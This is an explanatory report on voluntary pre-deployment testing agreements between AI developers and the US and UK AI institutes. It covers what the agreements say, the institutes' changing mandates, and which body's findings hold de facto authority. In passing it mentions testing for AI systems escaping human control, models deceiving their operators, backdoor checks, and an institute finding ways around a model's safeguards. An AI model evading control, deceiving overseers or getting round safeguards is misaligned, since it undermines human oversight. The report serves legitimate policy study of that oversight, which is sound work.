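# Pre-deployment AI testing agreements with the US and UK institutes, and whose findings count

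## The two institutes and what de facto jurisdiction would mean

In pre-deployment testing of artificial intelligence (AI), an outside body examines a new model before the developer releases it. Since 2024, a few leading developers, most of them American, have let two government bodies do this under voluntary agreements. One is Britain's AI Security Institute (the UK institute). The other (the US center) is a small unit at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. Since autumn 2026, it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

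No British or American law determines whose finding prevails when the two institutes disagree about a model, or requires a developer to act on either institute's findings. Each time an institute reports a danger, the developer decides whether to fix it, delay the release or go ahead. Over two years, those decisions could have formed a pattern of giving more weight to one institute's findings. That institute would then have de facto jurisdiction, which is authority held in practice without a law that grants it.

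### Why governments want to test before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The boundary is blurry, and the UK government acknowledged in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that people dispute the term, which it used for the cutting edge of the technology. Being general-purpose matters as much as being capable. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Nobody designs each of those abilities separately, so the developer learns what a new model can do largely by trying it out.

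Developers run such trials themselves, but in 2023 the British government complained that these lacked a common standard of quality, that most took place inside the companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results. It wanted evaluations free of commercial pressure. It also argued that only governments can run some national-security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. An examiner who does not know how a weapon works, for example, can hardly judge the quality of a model's advice on building one. Its early tests were to cover abilities useful to criminals and weapon-makers, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and behaviour that might let a system escape human control.

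Testing before release leaves the developer time to fix problems before the public has the model. Testers can still learn a good deal from a model already on sale, but a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded.

### Two bodies from one summit

In April 2023, the prime minister and the technology secretary announced Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which began with £100 million. The leading AI companies promised it priority access to their systems. In November, the government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and, on the second day, turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute inherited the Taskforce's research team, but the government wrote only that it would seek the same priority access for it.

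The American announcement came a day earlier. The US Department of Commerce said in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that it would set up a US AI Safety Institute through NIST to support its duties under an executive order on AI that the president had signed that week. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments in which researchers could test for risks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also promised a formal partnership with the British body, Rappler reported in *US to launch AI safety institute*. The British body began with a team of testers already at work, but it still needed the companies to agree to give it access. The American one began inside an agency that specializes in measurement and standards.

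On 2 November the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with AI companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed a statement on testing. The UK government's summary of the summit described the result as an agreement on "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement as the UK government published it, is more cautious. In it, governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". On the question of whose findings count, this wording favours the developer's home state, but the statement adds that the arrangement does not affect the responsibilities and powers of governments in countries where people use the models. Governments would also plan to share results with those countries when they could do so "safely,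 securely and appropriately".

The United States is the home state for most frontier models, and Britain is one of the many countries that use them. The statement therefore gave both countries a basis for testing, but it contains no rule on who tests first or what happens if they reach different conclusions.

### Thresholds, and why the measurer matters

Several developers have written safety frameworks, company policies that set out which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The level of capability that triggers a response is called a threshold. For example, a company might commit to adding stronger safeguards or withholding a model once it can carry out a serious cyberattack with little human help. The company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has reached it. An outside finding matters most near the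 threshold, where a modest difference in measurement changes what the company's policy requires.

Two competent teams testing the same model in good faith can easily report different numbers. Each has to choose how long the model may work, which tools it gets and how many attempts count. The British government warned in 2023 of an "evaluation-capability gap", meaning that evaluators may underestimate what a system can do. Results also depend on which version the tester receives. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have complied. Developers therefore frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as the US center, under its previous name CAISI, stated in May 2026.

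Because the American developer has users everywhere, the choice between those numbers affects people abroad. If the company goes by a low reading from Washington and releases the model with light safeguards, people in Manchester live with that decision as much as people in Ohio do. If it goes by a high reading from London, American customers may wait longer or get a more restricted product. Britain has little of its own to bargain with. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet, so the Indian Express overstated the case only slightly when it described Britain as home to no major AI developer in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models* (2026).

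### What jurisdiction means in law

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes its definitions of them from an influential summary of American foreign-relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply law, in particular through courts and administrative tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel people to comply. A legislature that passed a statute requiring a test before every AI release would be prescribing. A tribunal that found a company in breach would be adjudicating, and an official who fined the company or stopped the release would be enforcing.

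Both states could claim such powers over the same model. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) names territory and nationality as the fundamental bases of jurisdiction. A state may regulate what happens on its soil and what its nationals, including companies, do anywhere. The United States can therefore regulate an American developer on both grounds. Britain can regulate what the developer does in Britain, and it might also invoke the effects doctrine, under which a state may apply its law to conduct abroad that causes injury at home. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case, in which an international court upheld Turkey's right to try a person for an act outside Turkish territory that did harm within it. The doctrine is well established for physical effects, but Oxman notes that most of the controversy concerns economic effects, and that speech and the spread of information raise the same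 difficulty. That makes the doctrine harder to apply to software. Still, two states can have jurisdiction over the same matter at once, and international law does not automatically give the home state priority.

However, as Oxman explains, a state's domestic law determines what any particular organ of the state may do, and neither Britain nor the United States has given its testing institute much power.

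The UK institute cannot prescribe rules, because the government founded it as "not a regulator". It also does not adjudicate. The government defines its evaluations as having no pass or fail result and setting no conditions for deployment, and the institute neither certifies a model as safe nor takes responsibility for the decision to release it. It cannot enforce anything either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it has no legal power even to make a company share a model, and that it relies on developers' goodwill. When a parliamentarian asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (*AI Security Institute*, Parallel Parliament, 2025). Under that approach, a medical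 or financial regulator oversees how people use AI in its own field, and no one licenses the model itself.

The US center, CAISI, is in much the same position. It tests by agreement with the developers and gave "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of those agreements. The Associated Press, in a report that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), contrasted this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and then sets national safety standards. The AI testers can run tests and share the data publicly, but they can't set national standards.

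The American state still has power over the developers. In 2026 US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models for a time, as the Oxford Martin School recounts in *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*. That was jurisdiction in the full legal sense, but the state held it, not the testers. British campaigners want something closer to it for testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, has proposed a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when it identifies harm, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap* (2026).

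### Five signs of authority in practice

Even if neither institute has jurisdiction in law, one may still have it in fact. The five signs of de facto jurisdiction used here are access, order, publication, weight and veto. They were developed for this report and are not taken from any statute or treatise.

Access means that the body receives the model before release. It is necessary for almost everything else but proves little about jurisdiction on its own, since a developer can admit as many testers as it likes, including private firms. The kind of access also matters a great deal, because a month with the safeguards off allows more thorough testing than three days with the public version.

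Order means who gets the model first. An early tester can report a flaw while there is still time to retrain, but a late one may get the model after the release date is fixed. Scheduling alone can determine who goes first, so the order matters more when somebody has insisted on it.

Publication concerns whose findings the public sees. These may appear in the testing body's own reports or in the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A published finding is harder to ignore. But a tester may prefer to report a dangerous flaw privately, so a body that publishes nothing may have great influence or none.

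Weight is the hardest of the five to establish. A body's findings carry weight if the developer acts because of them, for example by adding a filter or declaring a threshold crossed. But developers also run their own tests and may already have known what the body found. The best evidence is a specific repair that the developer credits to the body.

Veto is the ability to delay a release or another body's access. An institute can have weight without a veto. In a House of Lords exchange of June 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*), a peer complained that the UK institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and that Anthropic had released it anyway. If so, the institute had no veto, but the complaint leaves open whether Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses first. A veto may also belong to a government body other than the institute. *OpenAI and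 Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (ITPro, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House asked two developers in September 2026 to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to that report, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, not the US center.

In a hypothetical case, a Californian company called Halden plans to release a model. Its safety framework requires strict safeguards before release if the model can break into a simulated company network without human help in at least half of all attempts. Both institutes run 40 attempts. The US center allows two hours for each and counts 12 successes (30%). The UK institute allows eight hours and better tools, and counts 26 (65%). Halden's framework sets no time limit, so neither team has made a mistake, and Halden has to choose which result to act on.

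| Sign | What would point to the US center | What would point to the UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Access | It gets the version without safeguards; London gets only the public one | The reverse |
| Order | It starts a month before London, at its own insistence | It starts first, and Washington works from its results |
| Publication | Halden's system card gives 30% and omits 65% | The institute publishes 65%, and Halden prints the figure |
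| Weight | Halden drops safeguards it had planned, citing the 30% | Halden adds strict safeguards, citing the 65% |
| Veto | Halden keeps the model from London until Washington has finished | Halden postpones the release at London's request |

Of the two entries for weight, Halden accepting the higher figure would be the stronger evidence, because Halden would give something up by doing so. A company that wants to release quickly has good reason to cite the lower figure, whoever produced it, so that choice may reflect its sales plans more than its respect for the US center.

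The signs can also conflict. Halden might hold the model back from London at Washington's request, then add strict safeguards because of what London found once it tested the model. The American side would then control the order of testing, while the British finding shaped the product. Or Halden might run its own test, get 45%, and follow neither institute. A single such episode would prove little. Before calling this de facto jurisdiction, one would want to see several developers defer to the same body over several releases, including some in which deferring delayed the developer or lost it customers.

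## What the testing agreements say

Any promise by a developer to put one institute's findings first would most likely be in the agreement that gives that institute access to the developer's models. Most of these agreements are memoranda of understanding, written statements of intended cooperation that courts normally do not enforce. Developers have signed some with the US center and others with the British government or its institute. The two governments have also signed a memorandum on cooperation between their institutes, but no developer is a party to it.

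Little of what the testing agreements say is public. The British government has published three memoranda with developers in full, but they deal mostly with public services, science and investment, and each contains only a short passage on the UK institute's work. The American agreements provide for access before release, but neither side appears to have published the texts. Outsiders know about them only from press releases and from remarks by officials and companies. An agreement may cover subjects, such as publication rights, that its press release leaves out.

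### Early promises to Britain, and the dispute over them

AI companies promised Britain access to their models before there was any published agreement. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The Next Web noted in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. The wording would have allowed a company to keep its promise by giving officials special access to a model already on sale.

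In February 2024 the UK institute reported that it had started pre-deployment testing, according to Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024). By then Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, which had volunteered for testing, were pressing the institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a brief summary of a Financial Times report. According to the summary, the institute already had access to unreleased models such as Google's Gemini Ultra, and no policy prevented a company from releasing a model in which testers had found risks. No agreement published since then specifies what happens if testers find risks.

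That spring, Politico reported that much of the promised access had not been provided. According to a summary of the report in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the UK institute before releasing them, and only Google DeepMind had.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies should not have to go through burdensome procedures in every jurisdiction, and that "our principal relationship is with the U.S. AI Safety Institute". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that his company was working with the UK institute on how government testing might work. He called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

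The institute's claim and Politico's report can both be true, because testing Google's models before release would count as starting pre-deployment testing, even if three other companies had given the institute nothing. Isaac and Larter (2025) later wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. That fits Politico's account, although Isaac and Larter did not say how many of those tests came before release. It is harder to judge whether the other companies broke a promise, since nobody had published the terms.

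Clegg's answer is the clearest statement by a developer in this period that one institute took priority. However, the US institute had not yet announced an agreement with any developer, so preferring it placed no burden on Meta at the time. The US center also did not name Meta when it announced agreements with companies in August 2024 and May 2026.

### The partnership between the institutes

On 1 April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum on cooperation between their institutes. The public has only a summary of its key elements, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, covering methods, infrastructure and processes. They also planned to do technical research together, consider staff exchanges, and run at least one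 joint test of a publicly accessible model. Such a test does not require a developer to grant early access, and the summary gives neither institute a right to see an unreleased model.

The institutes also intended to share information across all their activities, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". A confidentiality agreement with a developer would presumably count as a contract, in which case the developer could limit what one institute passes to the other. Secrecy laws could also prevent the US institute from sharing a classified result with the UK institute.

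The US Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, added that the partnership would take effect immediately. Donelan gave Parliament the same list of activities on 16 April, in a statement published as *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024). She said the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches, and she expected them to develop international standards for safety testing with other countries.

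None of these accounts includes a rule on which institute tests a model first, or on what happens if the institutes disagree. The shared approach to evaluation might have made disagreements rarer. In the hypothetical Halden case, one team allowed two hours for each attempt and the other allowed eight. Teams that agreed on time limits and tools beforehand would produce closer results, but if the results still differed, the developer would have to choose between them.

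The first known exchange of findings came within three months. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that it had given the model to the UK institute for testing before release. The UK institute had then passed its results to the US institute. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, quoted Anthropic as saying that the partnership between the two institutes had made this possible.

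In this case the UK institute tested the model first and the US institute received its results. This is only weak evidence of British authority, because the US institute did not yet have an agreement with Anthropic and so nobody had to choose between the two. Anthropic did not publish the terms of the UK institute's access, so it is not known whether the institute received a version without safeguards or whether Anthropic had to approve the transfer of results.

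### The American memoranda of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements with developers, separate memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each memorandum as a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on research into how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks.

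This is a much clearer promise than the one Britain had announced in 2023, since it names the stage at which the institute gets access. But NIST did not say how long before release the institute would receive major new models, or which models count as major, so it is unclear whether an upgraded version of an existing model would qualify. NIST also did not mention versions with the safeguards off, classified testing, publication, how a party could leave, or what a company should do if the two governments' testers reached different conclusions.

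The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. She contrasted them with SB-1047, a California AI safety bill that would have penalized violations and was then awaiting the governor's decision. A company that withheld a model from the US institute would face no comparable penalty under its memorandum.

#### One set of memoranda, one government

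As NIST described them, the August 2024 memoranda gave only the US institute access to the companies' models. Each memorandum was between a company and the US institute, and the UK institute was not a party.

The confusion probably comes from another sentence in NIST's announcement, which said the US institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute". That sentence describes how the two institutes would work together when advising the companies. It does not make the UK a party to the agreements or oblige the companies to send it anything. FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, distinguished the company agreements from the institutes' collaboration, noting that the institutes had their own memorandum with each other. Both institutes also used the initials AISI at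 the time, which added to the confusion.

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet test also shows that the UK institute had access to models before these memoranda. In a post that Jackson quotes, Clark described the work with the US institute as building on "earlier work we did this year" with the UK institute. Anthropic was therefore working with the UK institute under some other arrangement, whose terms remain unpublished. The later British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to existing partnerships with the UK institute.

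The US and UK agreements are separate. A company that stopped sending models to the UK institute would not breach its US memorandum, judging by what NIST has described, and the UK institute would not automatically lose access if the US government cancelled that memorandum.

The plan to give feedback together could have reduced conflict, because a company that received one agreed list of problems would not have to choose between two governments' findings. But NIST did not specify whether both institutes had to agree on the feedback, or whether the US institute could send its own view when they disagreed.

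OpenAI's comments that week put more emphasis on American leadership. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level" and that the US needed to continue to lead, SC Magazine reported. Jackson took this as a dig at the California bill rather than a preference for Washington over London. The timing supports her, since the state assembly had passed the bill the day before the announcement. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told her he hoped the work would offer a framework "that the rest of the world can build on". Neither man discussed what OpenAI would do if British and American findings differed.

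### Britain's published memoranda of 2025

In 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the UK institute's parent department, signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The government published all three.

The first is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Technology Secretary Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed on 13 February. It is mainly about using AI to help people find government information and services online, and Anthropic's announcement described it in much the same way. The parties also planned to explore work on scientific research, supply chains, start-ups and data about how people use AI in the economy. One sentence concerns the institute, and under it the department and Anthropic would continue their joint research, through Anthropic's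 partnership with the institute, on what AI systems can do, which security risks they pose and how to reduce those risks.

The memorandum contains no promise to provide a model before release or at any other stage. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute in September 2026, and no clause in the memorandum prohibited this. Anthropic may have made a firmer promise in its separate arrangement with the institute, but outsiders cannot check.

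On 21 July, the UK government published its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which Kyle and Altman had signed that day, according to the government's press release. OpenAI and the government agreed to collaborate on understanding and reducing security risks. This "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute to develop a new programme for sharing technical information, along with research on safety and work on safeguards. OpenAI described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore" various projects. Sharing technical information could help testers, for example if it covered how a company had run its own tests, but it is different from giving them access to the model.

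The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda end with nearly identical statements that each is voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase leaves room for separate contracts on matters such as confidentiality or access to a particular model, but it does not show that such contracts exist. Neither memorandum has an end date or a procedure for leaving, and because neither is binding, either side can stop cooperating.

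In the second half of 2025, the two governments agreed a wider memorandum on technology, known as the Tech Prosperity Deal. One clause of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* commits the two sides to advancing the partnership between their institutes, by then renamed CAISI and the AI Security Institute. They would work towards best practices in measurement and standards for AI models, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The clause does not repeat the 2024 plans for a joint test and for sharing information across all activities. This is not a sign that the earlier cooperation had ended, since the governments may have seen no need to repeat plans they had already agreed.

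#### Google DeepMind's two memoranda

Google DeepMind went further than Anthropic or OpenAI. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, published on 11 December 2025, provides for "priority technical access to its frontier models" for the UK institute. None of the other published British memoranda contains a promise of access. The company and the institute would also exchange more technical information, including on economic effects, emerging security risks and signs that AI progress is accelerating.

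The parties did not define "priority". It could mean that the institute gets a model before the public does, or before other outside testers, or that its requests are handled first. The same memorandum also gives British scientists "priority access" to Google DeepMind's research tools, where the phrase has nothing to do with testing before release. The clause leaves open whether the institute would receive models with their safeguards reduced. It also does not place Britain ahead of the United States, so the company could have honoured it while giving both institutes a new model on the same day.

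The Google memorandum is the only one of the three with a time limit, which is 36 months from the last signature. The contracting company is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed for it. Like the others, the memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it creates no financial commitments.

On the same day, Google DeepMind announced what appears to be a second memorandum, this one with the institute itself and for research. Isaac and Larter describe it as broadening a partnership that had centred on testing. Google DeepMind would share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute's researchers, and the two would publish joint reports. They planned to study how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, how models affect people emotionally, and how AI could change the economy.

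The plan for joint reports is the closest thing to a publication rule in any description of these agreements. But it applies to research findings, and does not settle whether the institute could publish a damaging test result about a Google model over the company's objection. The institute was one of several outside bodies that Google DeepMind allowed to test its models. Isaac and Larter also list private firms, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode.

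### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US center, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the most detailed public account of any American testing agreement. It covers research and evaluations before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release.

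NIST also wrote that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, part of a wider change in the center's mandate. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The August 2024 memoranda are therefore no longer current. Nobody has published the old and new versions side by side, so the public cannot tell whether the companies gave the center more access, less, or the same access for different purposes.

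Tom's Hardware concluded in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. That depends on whether Meta, which NIST did not name, counts as one. The outlet also noted that the agreements remained voluntary and that the center lacked permanent legal standing.

Two features of the 2026 agreements were absent from NIST's 2024 announcement. The first is safeguards-off testing, on models whose refusals and filters the developer has weakened or removed. NIST states that developers "frequently" supply such models, but this does not establish that the agreements require it. A developer might supply a version without safeguards for one model and refuse to for the next without breaking any publicly known term.

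The second is classified testing. According to NIST, the agreements support work in classified environments, where officials can use secret information that they could not take into an ordinary office or send to a company. An expert on nuclear weapons could, for example, compare a model's answer with classified design information. The result may be more informative than anything a developer can produce itself, but it is harder to publish, and harder for the UK institute to check unless American officials can share it.

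#### Other agencies and the TRAINS Taskforce

Officials from across the US government may take part in CAISI's evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. CAISI convenes the taskforce, which is made up of experts from different agencies.

This arrangement lets CAISI, a small unit inside a standards agency, bring in people who know about weapons or intelligence without employing them. It also gives the developer one main office to deal with. NIST called CAISI industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial AI systems, but that does not rank it above any foreign institute.

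The taskforce also makes it harder to know whose judgement a US finding reflects, because the finding may combine CAISI's measurements with the views of agencies that have their own priorities. NIST did not explain whether the taskforce votes on findings, whether its members see every result, or whether it can recommend delaying a release. The taskforce's known role is to provide expertise and feedback, and there is no public evidence that it has a veto.

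#### What NIST left out

In 2024, NIST described close collaboration with the UK institute in giving feedback to the companies. In May 2026, it did not mention the institute. The renegotiated memoranda may have dropped the cooperation or kept it, or the cooperation may have appeared only in the 2024 announcement and never in the memoranda. The omission shows little more than that the US center no longer advertised the cooperation alongside its own agreements.

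The terms for publication are equally unclear. NIST said the agreements support information-sharing but did not specify who may share what with whom. In November 2026, ABC News carried a report that the center had stopped publishing its research. A contractual right for developers to block publication could help explain this, but so could a decision by the center's superiors. The public descriptions of the agreements do not favour either explanation.

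#### Microsoft's agreement with Britain

Microsoft announced its agreements with the US and UK governments together, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Both involve testing the company's frontier models and assessing their safeguards, but Microsoft described different programmes for the two institutes.

Microsoft would work with the American side on better ways of testing models for unexpected behaviour, misuse and failures, including shared datasets and procedures. It would work with the UK AI Security Institute to study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities, how well safeguards work against them, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. The institute's notice, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, lists the same three subjects and gives no further terms.

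NIST stated that its agreements allow testing before release, but neither Microsoft nor the UK institute specified when the institute would receive a model. It may well get one early, though the announcements do not promise that. The plan to assess safeguards does not imply that Microsoft will supply a model without them, because testing a safeguard requires a version that still has it. Microsoft promised to apply what it learns from both partnerships to how it designs and releases its systems, without giving either institute's lessons priority.

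The joint announcement seems to have revived the confusion of 2024. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that xAI and the other companies had agreed to hand their models to both institutes. NIST had announced agreements with the American center only, and Microsoft is the only one of the three companies known to have announced a British agreement that day. Google DeepMind already had its British memoranda from December. Neither NIST's announcement nor Microsoft's contains any evidence of a British agreement with xAI.

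Under an executive order of June 2026, the White House also prepared a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, which it reported as finished on 1 August. It declined to disclose the contents or name the participating companies. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked several federal offices for the framework's text, list of participants and legal authority (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). Until someone publishes the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether it supplements, changes or replaces the CAISI memoranda.

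### The agreements side by side

In the table, "none" means the published text has no such term. "Unknown" means the full text is not public and the available descriptions do not cover the point.

| Agreement | What is public | Access and stage | Safeguards removed | Classified testing | Who may publish | How a party leaves | If findings conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes, April 2024 | Official summary | One joint test of a public model; no access to unreleased models described | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
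| Anthropic and UK institute, June 2024 test | Anthropic's statements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the US institute received the results | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic and US center; OpenAI and US center, August 2024 | Press release | Major new models, before and after release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; not binding | Unknown |
| Anthropic and UK government, February 2025 | Full text | None; existing research continues | None | None | None | No procedure; not binding | None |
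| OpenAI and UK government, July 2025 | Full text | None; existing partnership may expand | None | None | None | No procedure; not binding | None |
| Google DeepMind and UK government, December 2025 | Full text | "Priority technical access"; no stage given | None | None | None | Expires after 36 months; no early exit procedure; not binding | None |
| Google DeepMind and UK institute, research memorandum, December 2025 | Company's description | Proprietary models for research; stage unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Joint research reports | Unknown | Unknown |
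| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI with US center, May 2026 | Press release | Before and after release | Frequent in practice; duty unknown | Supported | Unknown | Unknown; voluntary | Unknown |
| Anthropic and OpenAI with US center, updated by May 2026 | Press release and spokesperson's remark | Before and after release | Frequent in practice; duty unknown | Probably supported | Unknown | Unknown; voluntary | Unknown |
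| Microsoft and UK institute, May 2026 | Two short announcements | Testing of frontier models; stage unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Microsoft plans to share lessons; institute's rights unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

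## How the two bodies' mandates, budgets and leadership changed

Since the agreements leave open whose findings prevail, a developer has to judge for itself how seriously to take each institute. It would want to know which dangers the institute looks for, whether it has the staff and computers to find them, and whether politicians can change what it reports. The two governments' answers to these questions were similar in November 2023 but differed widely by late 2026.

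### Britain's change from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the government's announcement, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

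Most of this was already in the 2023 plans for the institute's tests. The topic most clearly dropped was bias. The AI Security Institute kept manipulation, and has since published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. It has also since agreed to study the emotional and economic effects of AI with Google DeepMind. Like manipulation, these are not security questions in the ordinary sense.

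The institute also continued its research on loss of control. It lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" among the solutions it works on. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intended, and control means preventing it from doing harm even if alignment has failed. A body concerned only with criminals and hostile states would have little reason to study either, because both address the damage a system can do by evading its operators, without any malicious user.

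The institute describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It evaluates risks to public safety as well as national security, and it shares findings with allies. It dropped "safety" from its name but still works on much of that subject.

### America's change from safety to standards

The US institute started with a wide brief too. According to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*, its job in April 2024 was to advance AI safety through research, evaluation and guidelines for evaluators. It also carried out tasks from President Biden's executive order on AI, including guidance on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and on watermarking AI-generated content. A consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, unions and nonprofits supported the institute.

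President Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025. The institute survived, but its priorities began to change before it was renamed. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* relays a *Wired* report that managers had told staff to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in AI systems and encouraged them to test tools that could expand America's global position in AI.

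On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his complaint that governments had used regulation "under the guise of national security" and his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute never had the power to limit innovators, but developers could tell from his statement what attitude to expect from the new center.

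Lutnick directed CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" matters because it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model would deceive its operators than that a model can find a flaw in software. He did not exclude loss of control by name, but his wording gave the center little encouragement to study it.

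He also gave CAISI duties that the UK institute's stated mission does not include. CAISI was to assess rival countries' AI systems, check them for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence, and track international competition. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The US center's duty to protect American companies from foreign rules it considers excessive could bring it into conflict with the UK institute. Suppose the UK institute found that an American model could help a novice make a weapon, and British ministers responded by proposing a licensing law. The US center would be responsible both for measuring the same danger and for protecting American companies from the law if it considered the law excessive. Its scientists might still confirm the British result. But if the center disputed it,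 outsiders would have reason to wonder whether it did so to protect those companies.

Tom's Hardware judged in May 2026 that the center's core function, evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, had stayed largely the same. That is a fair description of the tests but less so of the whole organization. In a slide presentation that March, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Only secure deployment comes close to the original purpose of finding out whether a new American model is dangerous.

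The change also affected whom the center listened to. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society objected to Lutnick's description of CAISI as industry's main contact. CAISI's predecessor was also meant to work with universities and civil society. But Oduro recalls that NIST proposed a working group on society and technology at the consortium's first workshop in November 2023, then later turned it into one on safety and security. Some of the narrowing that people attribute to the Trump administration therefore began under Biden.

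### What each body kept, dropped and added

| Subject | UK institute since February 2025 | US center since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
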